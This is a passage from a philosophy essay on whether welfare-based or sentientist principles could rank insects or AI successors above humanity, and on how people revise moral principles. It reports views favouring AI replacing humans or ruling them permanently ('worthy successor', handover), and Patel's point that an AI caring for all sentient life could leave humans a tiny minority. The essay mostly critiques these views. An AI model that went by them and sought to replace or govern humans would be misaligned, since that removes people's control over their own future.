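Even if we are unsure whether the successors would be conscious, comparing expected welfare could still favour replacing us. Suppose there is a 10% chance that they would be sentient, and that they would then have 1,000 times our welfare. Their expected welfare is 100 times ours. The same kind of calculation favoured the insects, but this time we can put off the decision until we know more. If humanity has a long future ahead of it, waiting a century would forgo only a small part of what successors could gain.

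Shiller thinks it reasonable to doubt that we could ever know whether an artificial mind was conscious. But he warns that rejecting replacement only for this reason is precarious, because better science might remove the doubt. Anyone who would still object if the successors were known to be happy needs another reason.

### Who wants successors

Outside philosophy, some people in the technology industry openly favour replacement. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium on the idea of a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to take our place. Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, helped organise it at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Attendees came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that shape American AI policy. Some hoped to merge with machines rather than be replaced,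 and one speaker, former congressman Brad Carson, argued that AI should remain a tool.

Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. He suggested that if AI could carry the flame further and have better experiences than ours, we should let it. This is close to the argument from welfare, but other supporters have different reasons. Guillaume Verdon, who founded the effective accelerationism movement, speaks of faith in the universe's drive toward more intelligent systems, which could favour an intelligence that feels nothing. A researcher from a large AI company told the reporter that he didn't mind if humans died out, because AI systems learn from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them. His reason is surprisingly human-centred, since he takes consolation in AI's resemblance to us.

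Vox answers, much as Williams did, that no species deserves our place from a cosmic standpoint, and that "we're valuable to us". It also criticises older forms of humanism. Pope Leo's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* urges people to "remain profoundly human", but humans have always changed, and the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls it naive to base humanism on fixed human traits. A better humanism would have to say which changes we should want. Vox's answer shows why humans need not consent to their own replacement, but it doesn't show that their successors' lives would be worth less, since the successors would presumably be valuable to themselves too.

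The label "AI successionist" covers only some of those who expect humanity to give way to something else. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that many people in Silicon Valley reject the label but still want posthumans to replace our species, provided that these are transformed versions of themselves. In October 2026 Elon Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader" (a bootloader is the small program that starts up a computer). Many readers took him to mean that AI should replace us, according to *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026).

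Handing over control is different from dying out. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a large AI company who expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He didn't prefer this outcome, but he saw no other option once superintelligence exists, and he thought it much better than everyone dying. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Connor Williams, 2026) cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community supports such a handover. Amodei, who leads Anthropic, has denied that he or the company supports one. Humans might be very happy under such a ruler, so a hedonist would have little reason to object. An objection has to rest on the value of governing ourselves, which some objective list theories include in welfare.

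### Teaching AI to care about all sentient life

People who want humans to survive also face the choice between a wider principle and a human-centred one, because they have to decide what a powerful AI should care about. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, proposed building an AI that cares about sentient life. He thought this might be easier than building one that cares only about humans, because the AI would be sentient itself. He suggested that humans feel some empathy for animals because we model others with the same brain circuits we use to model ourselves, and that an AI might come to care about other sentient beings in the same way.

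Patel answered that most sentient beings would then be AIs. He said there might be trillions of them, and eventually quadrillions, so caring about sentient life might be the wrong criterion if the goal was for humans to keep some control over the future. A quadrillion AIs would outnumber 8 billion humans by 125,000 to 1. Sutskever agreed that the criterion might not be the best one, but thought it deserved a place on a short list of ideas. He added that it would help to limit the power of the most powerful systems, because we might not like what an extremely powerful AI did if it cared for sentient life single-mindedly.

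The argument from empathy has a further weakness. If empathy comes from modelling others on oneself, it should be strongest toward similar beings, which for an AI would be other AIs. Human empathy for animals has not stopped us from building factory farms. An AI that cared about us the way we care about pigs would give us little protection, even if its designers had succeeded in making it care somewhat about sentient life.

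Adrià Moret's *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* proposes a more detailed version of the wider approach. It starts from Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, on which a superintelligent AI would do what humans would agree they wanted if they knew more and had much longer to think. Moret would extend this to all sentient beings. To show the problem with including only humans, he imagines an AI that works out the considered wishes of men only, or of one company's chief executive. Everyone else would have to hope that those people turned out to care about them. Animals and digital minds would be in the same position under Yudkowsky's proposal, and Moret fears this could cause astronomical suffering.

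Defenders of the human version reply that if animals matter, humans who thought about it long enough would realise this, and the AI would then protect animals anyway. Moret answers that we can't be sure they would, especially given how humans treat animals now. Yudkowsky also thinks it would be unfair for programmers to impose their own concern for animals on people who don't share it. Moret replies that it is just as unfair to leave out others the AI will affect.

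Moret's proposal includes a safeguard against the problem Patel raised. An AI that tried to satisfy whoever would exist after its actions could create vast numbers of digital minds with very easily satisfied wishes, and then ignore everyone else. Moret would instead have the AI act at each moment on the wishes of the beings that already exist. New minds would count only once they existed, and the beings that already counted would foresee this when deciding whether to create them.

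This stops the AI from choosing its own electorate, but it does not put humans in charge. If each sentient being counted equally, insects would outnumber us from the start, and nobody knows what an insect would want if it could think for longer. Moret expects that animals would mainly want to avoid suffering, which is compatible with our survival. Existing beings could also decide to create successors, who would then have a say in what came next. After enough rounds of this, humans might be as small a minority as Patel feared.

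Moret is unsure whether anyone should try to carry out his proposal. An AI designed to care about digital minds might create many of them and misjudge their suffering, and a mistake in its programming could make it pursue the opposite of what everyone wanted. If people who favour the human version fought back, animals might end up worse off than if nobody had tried to include them.

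## How people revise their views when a principle gives an unwelcome answer

Shiller accepted that readers might treat his case for replacing humanity as proof that one of its assumptions is false. The argument that insects outweigh us invites the same response. Both depend on a conditional claim, that if the principle holds, humans come second. People who agree about this can still reason in opposite directions:

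- The principle holds, so humans come second.
- Humans do not come second, so the principle does not hold.

Both inferences are valid. A person can't consistently accept the principle and the conditional while denying the conclusion, but logic doesn't determine which of the three to change.

It is often easiest to deny that the principle implies the unwelcome answer. A principle about welfare has implications for insects only when combined with facts about what insects feel and how many there are. Someone who doubts those facts can keep both the principle and the priority of humans, but that priority then depends on what biologists discover.

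### The conflict in numbers

Suppose Ruth is 70% confident in the principle that equal interests count equally, whoever has them. She is also 95% confident that humanity's interests do not come second to those of insects. If the principle implies that they do come second, she has to change at least one of these confidence levels. The conclusion is true whenever the principle is true, so it must be at least as probable as the principle, but Ruth gives it only a 5% chance.

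Ruth could keep both figures by doubting the facts. Suppose the principle puts humans second only if insects can feel enough. She then has to put the probability that they can at 35% or less, because 0.7 + 0.35 − 1 = 0.05. With any higher figure, the probability that the principle and the factual claim are both true would be more than 5%.

If she is sure of the facts, she has to change her moral opinions. One way to work out by how much is to treat the two opinions as independent, list the four combinations and remove the impossible one:

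| Combination | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Principle true, humans come second | 3.5% | 10.4% |
| Principle true, humans do not come second | 66.5% | Impossible |
| Principle false, humans come second | 1.5% | 4.5% |
| Principle false, humans do not come second | 28.5% | 85.1% |

Her confidence in the principle falls from 70% to about 10%, while her confidence that humans do not come second falls from 95% to 85%. Both fall, but the belief she was less sure of falls further. If her starting confidences had been reversed, her confidence in the principle would have fallen only to 85%.

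The calculation can't tell Ruth whether she was entitled to the figures she started with. Most of the philosophical dispute is about those figures.

### Reflective equilibrium

When a principle gives an unwelcome answer, philosophers usually turn to a method called reflective equilibrium. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, quote Norman Daniels's definition, in which people work back and forth among their judgments about cases, their principles and the theoretical considerations that bear on both, revising any of these until they fit together acceptably.

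*Generics, Generalism, and Reflective Equilibrium* (Lerner and Leslie, 2013) quotes Nelson Goodman on rules of inference. Goodman said that we amend a rule if it yields an inference we are unwilling to accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to amend. John Rawls later described how we revise moral principles in much the same way.

Ruth might first amend her principle so that interests add up only when they are similar in strength, which would let her save a neighbour before ten million ants. She would then have to check the amended principle against other cases, and might notice that it makes mosquito control harder to justify. She could amend the principle again, accept fewer mosquito nets or go back to the original version. She would stop when none of her principles or judgements about cases seemed worth changing.

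A set of beliefs can fit together and still be wrong. Someone who starts out firmly believing that only their own nation counts could also bring their principles and judgments into agreement. People can also add so many exceptions to a principle that it fits every judgment but explains none of them. Lerner and Leslie still think we should prefer the principle that fits more of our judgments about cases unless we have an independent reason to doubt those judgments, and Singer thought we had one.

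### Distrusting judgments about cases

In a 1974 article that Lerner and Leslie quote, Singer asked why we should not assume that our judgments about particular cases come from "discarded religious systems", warped views of sex, and customs that groups once needed to survive. If they do, he thought it would be best to forget those judgments and start again from moral axioms as close to self-evident as possible.

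This is a debunking argument, which tries to weaken a belief by explaining why people would hold it even if it were false. Applied to the priority of humans, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Evolution favoured people who put their own group first, and humans benefit from using animals.
2. We would therefore tend to believe that humans come first whether or not this was true.
3. If we would hold a belief whether or not it was true, the fact that we hold it is little evidence for it.
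4. Therefore, our conviction that humans come first is little evidence that they do.

The evolutionary part of the first step explains loyalty to a tribe better than loyalty to a species. Natural selection favors people who help relatives and allies, and for most of history other humans were often rivals. Concern for a stranger on another continent is harder to explain this way. Our indifference to the animals we eat clearly serves our interests, so the argument undermines that indifference more than it undermines our concern for humans.

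Evolution can also explain why pain seems bad, so Singer needs an axiom that can't be dismissed on evolutionary grounds. Impartiality may be one, because believing that a stranger's pain matters as much as my own doesn't help my genes spread. But a principle can be attractive for other reasons unrelated to its truth.

### Distrusting principles

Lerner and Leslie describe one such reason. "Ducks lay eggs" is true even though male ducks don't. Linguists call such a sentence a generic, a generalisation that allows exceptions. "All ducks lay eggs" is a universal generalisation, and a single male duck makes it false. Yet in an experiment by Leslie, Sangeet Khemlani and Sam Glucksberg, adults accepted false universal statements of this kind 51% of the time.

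Ignorance about ducks does not fully explain the participants' mistake. In a later experiment, participants also took a test of whether they knew that only one sex had the property. When the test came last, in 40% of trials people accepted the universal statement and then showed they knew it had exceptions. When the test came first, they still made this mistake in 19% of trials.

Lerner and Leslie think that we judge universal statements partly by whether the corresponding generic sounds right, and reject them only if we look for a counterexample and find one. They expect the same mistake in ethics. The generic "lying is wrong" can be true even if it is permissible to lie to a murderer about where the victim is hiding, but the universal "lying is always wrong" cannot. If the generic makes the universal seem obvious, the universal's appeal is weak evidence for it. A philosopher who uses that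 appeal to overrule a judgment about a case also discards the counterexample that would have corrected the mistake.

Ruth's principle could be an overgeneralisation of this sort. "Equal interests count equally" sounds right when we compare two people, or even a person and a dog, but insects might be an exception, as male ducks are to "ducks lay eggs". "Every human matters more than any animal" is also a universal statement, though, and it could owe its appeal to a generic that allows exceptions for Martians or talking dogs. Lerner and Leslie defend trusting judgments about particular cases, whichever view these support. It is doubtful that anyone has a clear intuition about a case involving 10¹⁹ insects, so the choice between a neighbour and an anthill is a better test.

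Their evidence about morality is indirect, since the experiments with ducks and lions did not include questions about right and wrong. They cite a study by Jay Van Bavel and colleagues in which participants judged actions such as adopting a child or carrying a concealed knife. Participants' opinions about whether everyone should have to perform an action, or nobody should be allowed to, followed their moral evaluations more closely than their practical ones. Even if people generalise readily in ethics, that doesn't show that they are wrong to do so.

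The argument also affects only the support a principle gets from seeming true in itself. Lerner and Leslie set aside the support it gets from explaining many judgments better than its rivals do. Singer's rule of equal consideration has some support of this kind, because it explains what is wrong with racism, sexism and factory farms.

Suppose the debunking argument would lower Ruth's initial confidence about humans from 95% to 60%, and Lerner and Leslie's argument would lower her initial confidence in the principle from 70% to 50%. The same calculation then gives:

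| Argument that Ruth accepts | Confidence in the principle | Confidence that humans do not come second |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 85% |
| Debunking only | 48% | 31% |
| Lerner and Leslie only | 5% | 90% |
| Both | 29% | 43% |

The reductions are invented, but as in the last row, someone who takes both arguments seriously may end up with little confidence in either the principle or the priority of humans.

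### What happens in experiments

Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, tested whether one case can weaken people's belief in a principle. They asked 195 people online to judge six short stories. For one group, the last story was about a surgeon who could kill a patient and use the organs to save five others. The control group did not read that story. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, whether in life-or-death situations one should "always take whatever means necessary to save the most lives".

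About six hours later, 67 of the participants rated the statement again. Among them, those who had read about the surgeon agreed with the statement less than the control group did, by 0.79 standard deviations immediately after reading the stories and by 0.59 after the delay.

A second experiment, with 117 people in the final sample, produced the same pattern. It also included people who rated the principle only after the delay. Among them, a randomly chosen member of the control group agreed with the principle more than a randomly chosen reader of the surgeon story about 67% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. These people had no earlier rating to repeat, so the story seems to have weakened their belief in the principle.

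Six hours is a short time, and most participants in both experiments did not come back. Horne and colleagues also acknowledge that some people may not have thought of "whatever means necessary" as including murder. Those people may have discovered what the principle meant without changing their minds. Since almost everyone condemns the surgeon, the experiments also don't show what people do when the case is less clear, as it is with insects.

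Judgments about cases also change without any argument. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked 288 people to judge six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, and then to judge them again about a week later. On average, 14% of participants reversed their verdict on a given dilemma, and 54% reversed at least one verdict. If these dilemmas have correct answers, at least one verdict in each reversed pair was wrong, so at least 7% of all verdicts were wrong. That is higher than the 5% error rate implied by 95% confidence, though careless answers may account for some of the errors.

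Answers to the surgeon case were the most stable, with only 8% of participants switching sides. This may be why the case can lower people's confidence in a principle. Few of the switches seemed to have reasons behind them. After a third round, only about 19% of the reversals came from people who said they had changed their minds through thought or discussion.

Which judgment people revise may also depend partly on which case they consider first. Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, discuss an experiment by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman in which participants compared pushing a person to their death with killing someone by flipping a switch, in each case to save five others. Participants were more likely to rate the two acts as equivalent if they read about pushing first. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, concluded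 from their own experiment that such effects count against the reliability of some moral judgments.

*Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition* (Oktar, Lerner and colleagues, 2023) examines a longer and more realistic attempt to change people's minds. The researchers compared 137 Princeton students taking a semester of moral philosophy with 62 students who were not taking the course. Both groups rated controversial practices such as eating meat, abortion and the death penalty on seven-point scales at the beginning and end of the semester.

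The philosophy students' views changed by about a quarter of a point more, on average, than the other students' did. They also reported relying more on deliberation and less on intuition. Only the fall in reliance on intuition predicted changes in view, while students who deliberated more became more confident. Views on eating meat were among those that changed most, and views on abortion hardly changed. Animal testing was the only issue on which the fall in reliance on intuition was statistically significant on its own.

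This fits the idea that reasons change minds by making people doubt their first reactions, which is how debunking arguments are supposed to work. But students chose whether to take the course, and they reported on their own thinking. Half of the philosophy students also spent part of their weekly discussions on how intuition can bias people, with almost no measurable effect. Oktar and colleagues say the exercise may have been too weak or the sample too small. For now, there is little evidence that warning people about their intuitions is enough to change their views.

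Other research suggests that people may have reasons they can't state. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues told participants about taboo acts that hurt nobody, including consensual incest. Only 20% initially found the incest acceptable, and only 32% did after an experimenter had rejected the others' objections. Haidt concluded that intuition usually produces the judgment and that people look for reasons afterwards.

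Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, suspected that people were reacting to the risk of harm. They gave 636 people a story about either two cousins who have sex or a woman who eats human flesh. Some then read about three ways the act could have caused harm, and others read about three neutral ways events could have gone differently. Those who read about possible harms rated the cousins' act 5.04 out of 7 for wrongness, compared with 4.57 in the other group. The ratings for eating human flesh were 6.46 and 6.11.

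These effects are small, and the reminders pushed people further in a direction most already leaned. Stanley and colleagues also describe a 2018 study in which participants rarely changed their minds after considering reasons against their first decision and often became more confident in it. Even so, if people can respond to a risk they can't name, someone who can't explain why a child comes before an anthill may still have a reason.

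According to Rehren and Blunden, most experiments that encouraged or discouraged reflection found no significant effect on moral judgments. They also report that almost 80% of published studies on reasoning and moral judgment used dilemmas about sacrificing people. They know of no research showing whether changes of mind caused by reasoning usually last. Small changes could add up as people keep thinking about an issue, but only if each change lasts until the next one.

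People's reports that their views have changed are not reliable. In one of the experiments in *Moral Believer or Moral Problem-Solver?*, participants who considered a moral belief together with a difficult practical situation reported more change in their attitudes than other participants did, but the two groups made similar moral judgments.

### Two changes of mind

Philosophers and writers sometimes explain at length why they revised a principle. Peter Singer was a preference utilitarian for decades, but in a 2014 book with Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek he defended hedonistic utilitarianism, which counts only pleasure and pain.

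Singer had earlier followed his teacher R. M. Hare, who thought moral judgments prescribe actions rather than state facts. On Hare's view, someone who prescribes for everyone has to give equal weight to what everyone wants, which leads naturally to a theory based on preferences. Parfit's work helped persuade Singer that some moral claims are objectively true. If they are, we can ask whether a preference is worth satisfying. Parfit imagined a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, so he would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on a Wednesday. It is hard to believe that giving this man what he wants would be good for him.

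Singer's new principle also had unwelcome implications, such as the value it gave to life in Nozick's experience machine. It still covered every animal that can feel, so it did not put humans first. However, it excluded agents with goals but no feelings, which a preference view might have to include.

Agents of that kind led another writer in the opposite direction. *Might wireheaders turn into paperclippers?*, a post on an effective altruism forum, discusses the hope for a distant future with vast numbers of happy posthuman minds. The author asks how we could tell that a mind very different from ours was happy. One answer is that it is happy when its reward function, the measure of success that guides its behaviour, is satisfied. But then an AI that wanted only to make paperclips would be happy in a universe full of paperclips, and few people would call that universe good. The author gives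 an even simpler example, an electrical switch with one position labelled "pleasure" and the other "pain".

The author concludes that satisfied reward functions are not enough and decides to base morality on human experience as we know it. Animals' experiences matter to the extent that they resemble ours. The author still wants to prevent human extinction for the sake of future humans, but finds the case less overwhelming than before because many posthuman futures no longer seem valuable.

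The switch is a good counterexample to the claim that satisfied reward functions are valuable. It doesn't count against the claim that felt happiness is valuable, because a hedonist can agree that the switch is worthless since it feels nothing. The author could therefore have made a smaller revision by keeping sentience as the principle and no longer treating reward functions as a sign of it. But the author doubts that science can settle which beings are conscious, and tentatively suggests defining consciousness as similarity to one's own mind.

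That definition gives unwelcome answers too. It would make a person in sub-Saharan Africa less conscious than one of the author's fellow Americans, which the author is very reluctant to accept. The author offers the consolation that nearly all humans are so similar that the difference would be negligible. The definition would also make concern for humans a derived value, because humans would matter for their resemblance to the person judging, not for being human.

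In the comments, a reader imagined a species that had never known love or humour and therefore saw no value in them. The reader thought this species would be making a mistake. Someone defending the post, apparently its author, replied that the species would merely have different values, and that nobody could show it to be objectively wrong.

### Correcting an error or deciding what to care about

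Moral realists think that some things matter whatever anyone thinks or wants, so they see people who revise their moral views as trying to correct an error. Moral anti-realists deny that anything matters in this way. Many of them think that what people should do depends on what they care about, or would care about if they fully understood the facts. On that view, people who revise their values are either finding out what they care about or changing it.

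*Ruling out Helium-Maximizing* (2021) responds to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's question of whether it could turn out that we ought to produce as much helium as possible, even if nothing about helium would ever appeal to us. Three views differ on this question, and they also differ on the case where humans could never care about insects as much as a wider principle requires, however well they understood what insects feel.

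| View | Does what we should do depend on what we care about? | What follows if full understanding would never move us to put insects first? |
|---|---|---|
| Externalist realism | No | Perhaps we should still put them first |
| Internalist realism | No, but anyone who fully understood it would care | It is not true that we should put them first |
| Internalist anti-realism | Yes | We have no reason to put them first |

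Each view has a problem. Externalist realists have to accept that people might understand everything about morality and remain unmoved by it. Internalist realists have to explain how merely understanding a fact could make anyone care, whatever they cared about before. Internalist anti-realists seem committed to saying that if an AI would still want only paperclips after full reflection, it should make them at the expense of human lives.

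*Ruling out Helium-Maximizing* defends moral realism against the worry that the moral truth could turn out to be anything. It argues that the most basic moral truths could not have been different, and that if we can know them at all, we can know them by reasoning alone. It is therefore unclear that a mistaken view such as helium-maximising is possible in any deep sense. This is less reassuring about insects, because the argument for caring about them starts from the badness of pain, which nearly everyone already accepts, whereas nothing we care about leads to maximising helium.

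Debunking arguments also work differently for anti-realists. If there is no independent truth about whether humans come first, evolution can't have led us away from it. But learning where an attitude came from can still change it. A woman who realises that she discounts the pain of pigs mainly because she enjoys bacon may no longer want to discount it.

Carlsmith asks why people who don't believe in moral facts should behave like scientists, adjusting a principle to fit their intuitions as if both described facts to be discovered. He thinks ethics is better understood as an especially general form of deciding what to do. If he is right, Ruth's percentages can't be estimates of a moral fact, though they might be predictions about what she would endorse after more thought.

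Ruth's conflict may also be less severe than it looked. Contradictory descriptions of a fact can't both be true, but a person can care about two things that compete, such as living near her parents and working abroad. Ruth might care about all suffering and also about humanity, and give each some weight. She would have to choose when they conflicted, but that would not prove either concern mistaken. She contradicts herself only if she insists that equal interests must count equally whatever else she cares about. Realists can also believe that both concerns are basic, but they have to defend this as true.

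Anti-realists can still be wrong about their own values. If the forum post's author stopped valuing posthuman minds because of a counterexample about switches, but would on reflection care about any mind that was really happy, then valuing only human experience was a mistake by the author's own standards.

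## The costs of revising, and of refusing to revise

People who can't decide between a principle and their concern for humans still have to act. Ruth's confidence that equal interests count equally ranged from 5% to 48%, depending on which arguments she accepted. If she follows the principle and gives human welfare a lower priority, she may harm people because of a mistake. If she refuses, she may go on harming beings who matter as much as people do. An anti-realist can take "mistake" to mean a choice Ruth would reject if she fully understood what she cared about.

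### Mistakes that nobody can undo

A change of belief does harm only through what people do because of it, and the danger is greatest when their actions remove everyone who could notice the mistake. This would happen if people who valued intelligence let more intelligent beings that feel nothing replace them, and feeling was what actually mattered.

Most revisions are less final. A government that banned insecticides out of concern for insects could lift the ban ten years later, but it could not undo the deaths of children from malaria in the meantime.

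### Estrangement

Some costs would remain even if the principle were true. Stocker (1976), in *The schizophrenia of modern ethical theories*, argued that nobody can take their motives from these theories without losing much of what makes life good. In one example, you are in hospital, bored after a long illness, when Smith visits. You thank him for coming all the way across town, and he replies that he always tries to do his duty. You take this for modesty, but as you talk, you realize he means it. He came because he thought he ought to, or perhaps because he knew of nobody who needed cheering up more and would be easier to cheer up.

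Stocker thought that love and friendship require acting for the other person's sake, so people who adopt a theory's reasons as their motives will have no real friends. To have friends, they must act from motives that the theory leaves out. Stocker called this split between reasons and motives "moral schizophrenia".

His objection applies to theories of duty as well as to utilitarianism. It also applies to the human-centred view, because a visitor who said "I came because you are a human being" would be no more comforting than Smith. The example supports attachment to particular people, which is different from attachment to the species. But a wider principle can make the problem worse, since it may require Smith to leave the hospital and help insects instead.

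In *Against Utilitarianism*, Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist in poor health who has small children and can't find work. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that studies chemical weapons. George opposes such research, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who will probably pursue the research with more enthusiasm. Williams thought utilitarians would find it obvious that George should accept. In his view, they leave out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves.

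For a utilitarian, George's convictions are one source of satisfaction among many, so what he should do depends largely on what other people want. Hauptli (2013), in *Lecture Supplement on Bernard Williams' "Against Utilitarianism"*, quotes Williams's conclusion that expecting someone to set aside their own projects whenever the utilitarian calculation goes against them is "in the most literal sense, an attack on his integrity". A children's nurse who came to believe that insects' interests outweigh humanity's would be in George's position, because her life's work would be right only as long as the total of interests favoured it.

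Railton's *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984) compares two husbands to defend the view that we should do whatever has the best consequences. John explains his devotion to Anne by saying that people should help when they are in a good position to, and that he knows her needs better than anyone else. Juan says that he loves Linda and that it means a lot to him to do things for her. He gives a more general reason only when a friend asks about all the needier people he could help. He then says that the world is better when people can have marriages like his, and that people who try to save the world alone burn out.

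Juan is what Railton calls a sophisticated consequentialist. He wants to live in the way that does the most good, but he doesn't calculate before every choice, because that would often do less good. He acts for Linda's sake, though he would change his life if he came to think it morally indefensible. Railton also thinks some distance from our attachments is healthy. A loving husband can be overprotective, and people who never question the commitments they grew up with lack autonomy.

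*The Alienation Objection*, an article from an online introduction to utilitarianism, concedes that Railton's reply may not satisfy everyone. The reply justifies Juan's love for Linda by its usefulness, whereas most people think love is a better reason to help her than usefulness is. The article prefers to combine Railton's reply with the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell's idea that total welfare matters only because each individual matters. A utilitarian can then visit a friend simply to cheer him up.

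Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, argue that the problem goes beyond motives, because relationships also differ in the conditions that govern them. Linda might mind that Juan would leave her if the marriage stopped being for the best, even if he never thinks about that condition. Railton had argued that nearly every commitment is conditional on something, and that critics would have to show this condition would ruin the marriage.

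That is a good defence of Juan, whose marriage probably does make the world better, but it works less well for humanity as a whole. Sebo puts humans first for now because we can help everyone else, so humanity has roughly the place in his theory that Linda has in Juan's life. If successors could help others better than we can, this reason would no longer hold, and Railton's reply would give no reason to keep putting humans first. Chappell's idea doesn't secure that priority either, since direct concern for a great many insects could outweigh direct concern for a friend.

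### Being argued into anything

People who give up a conviction whenever they can't find the flaw in an argument against it are at the mercy of whoever argues best. Suppose someone tries to convince Ruth that the world would be better with far fewer people:

1. Equal pains are equally bad, whoever feels them.
2. Insects feel pain.
3. Growing food for one person causes insects more pain than that person's life contains happiness.
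4. Only the total balance of pleasure and pain matters.

If Ruth is 80% sure of each step in a four-step argument, given the steps before it, she should be only 41% sure of all four, because 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41. But if she treats each step as settled once she has accepted it, she will reach the end with no doubts. This makes long arguments especially risky. Anyone who already wants to harm people can also look for a premise that would permit it.

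A fixed commitment to human welfare would stop Ruth from acting on this argument, even if the argument were sound. A less rigid safeguard is to require much more confidence before harming people than before harming other beings. Ruth might then support research into farming methods that kill fewer insects while still refusing to welcome a famine.

### Loss of trust

Other people have to live with someone who follows arguments wherever they lead. Stocker describes a patient in a psychiatric hospital who asks his psychiatrist when he can leave. The psychiatrist says "very soon", but the patient then learns that the psychiatrist tells patients whatever he thinks will do them good to hear. The patient might work out what the answers really mean by studying the psychiatrist's theories, but the two could no longer have an ordinary conversation.

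Citizens would face a similar difficulty if their government protected them only as long as a wider principle supported it. Williams imagined a small racial minority that does no harm but makes a prejudiced majority very uncomfortable. If prejudiced feelings count, total welfare might be higher without the minority. Williams noted that a utilitarian may want to leave such feelings out, and total welfare would then be higher if the minority stayed. But its members would still know that their safety depended on a calculation of total welfare.

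Utilitarians can answer that trust is valuable, so they have good reason to make firm promises and keep them. Railton complicates this answer by denying that a true moral theory must always be one that people could openly teach without violating it. In his extreme example, a demon punishes humanity whenever people fail to reason like Kantians, and consequentialists would then have reason to erase their own theory from human memory. If a theory can give its followers reason to hide it, their promises might also be things they say because it is useful. A wider principle based on rights has less of this problem, because it protects each person even when breaking a promise to them would do more good.

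### What other beings pay

Holding human welfare fixed protects humans from these dangers, but much of the resulting harm falls on others. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous utilitarian blogger, quotes Evan Williams's challenge to name one past society that did not oppress people for irrelevant reasons, fight unnecessary wars or allow torture. The blogger thinks it would be very suspicious if ours were the first society to avoid going badly wrong.

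As with most of Karnofsky's examples, concern for every human being would have been enough to condemn these wrongs. But the record also shows that exclusion lasts because the people who benefit from it make the decisions and those who suffer can't make themselves heard. Bentham's Bulldog points out that most people who ignore the suffering of wild animals have never considered the question. Someone who has decided never to revise their view has no reason to consider it.

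People who treat a value as fixed also have little to say to anyone who starts from a different one. When Moret's proposal appeared on the forum LessWrong, one reader imagined defining "suffering", as a moral term, to mean suffering by humans, so that animals' pain would not count even though it might be biologically identical to ours. If someone objected, the reader could reply that they held different axioms and that logic could not settle which was right. Moret answered that arguments do change minds, and that many readers of Singer's *Animal Liberation* had concluded that their own most basic intuitions had implications they hadn't expected.

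Moret's answer fits people who already think pain is bad and have never thought much about animals. It doesn't help with someone whose concern really stops at humans. The reader proposed comparing the societies the two axioms would produce and asking which one people find more appealing. This might work among humans, who share many instincts, but a Martian with a basic concern for Martians would probably choose differently. The two species could bargain or fight, but neither could show the other that it was mistaken. Sentientists would have the same problem with an agent that cared only about paperclips. The sentientists' advantage is that more of the beings we might meet could share their starting point.

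The reader's definition of "human" also shows how hard it is to deal with new kinds of being. It included members of *Homo sapiens* and accurate computer copies of human minds. A copy would have no human body, so it was presumably included because it would think and feel as the original did. But then a mind that thought and felt the same way without being a copy of anyone would seem to qualify too. People who believe that only humans count can either include the copy without giving a reason or give a reason that may cover other beings.

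### Revising or keeping, with numbers

Ruth can compare the two kinds of mistake by putting them on one scale. Suppose her country must decide whether to move resources from humans to insects. If it moves them and the principle is false, the loss is 1 unit a year. If it keeps putting humans first and the principle is true, the loss is 3 units a year, because insects are so numerous.

| Choice | Principle true | Principle false |
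|---|---|---|
| Revise | No loss | 1 unit a year |
| Keep | 3 units a year | No loss |

When Ruth accepted both the debunking argument and Lerner and Leslie's argument about overgeneralising, she was 29% confident in the principle. Her expected loss is then 0.71 × 1 = 0.71 units a year if she revises and 0.29 × 3 = 0.87 if she keeps putting humans first, so she should revise. When she accepted neither argument, she was 10% confident. Her expected loss is then 0.90 if she revises and 0.30 if she doesn't, so she should keep putting humans first. The two losses are equal when she is 25% confident.

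These sums assume that both mistakes would last equally long. Suppose instead that the effects could last a hundred years, but people will find out after ten whether the principle is true. They will then correct any mistake they still can.

| Which choice can people reverse? | Total loss if they revise wrongly | Total loss if they keep wrongly | Revise if confidence is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either one | 10 | 30 | 25% |
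| Only keeping | 100 | 30 | 77% |
| Only revising | 10 | 300 | 3% |
| Neither | 100 | 300 | 25% |

If Ruth is 29% confident in the principle, she should support turning some farmland into a reserve, because people could plough it again. With the same confidence, she should oppose letting humanity die out, because that could not be undone. If keeping things as they are would wipe out the last bees, 4% confidence would be enough to justify a reversible effort to save them, because nobody could bring them back.

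The advantage of waiting depends on what people will learn. If there is an even chance that they will discover the truth after ten years, wrongly refusing to revise loses an average of 165 units, and the 77% threshold falls to 38%. If they will never find out, the threshold falls to 25%, and being able to reverse a choice doesn't help. Someone who wants to delay a final step should therefore be able to explain how we will learn from the delay. Biologists may well learn more about what insects feel, but philosophers have argued about population ethics for decades without agreeing.

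### Spreading confidence over several theories

Ruth's calculation is a simple way to act under moral uncertainty. She weights each theory by her confidence in it rather than choosing one. But a theory with enormous stakes can determine the result even if she has little confidence in it.

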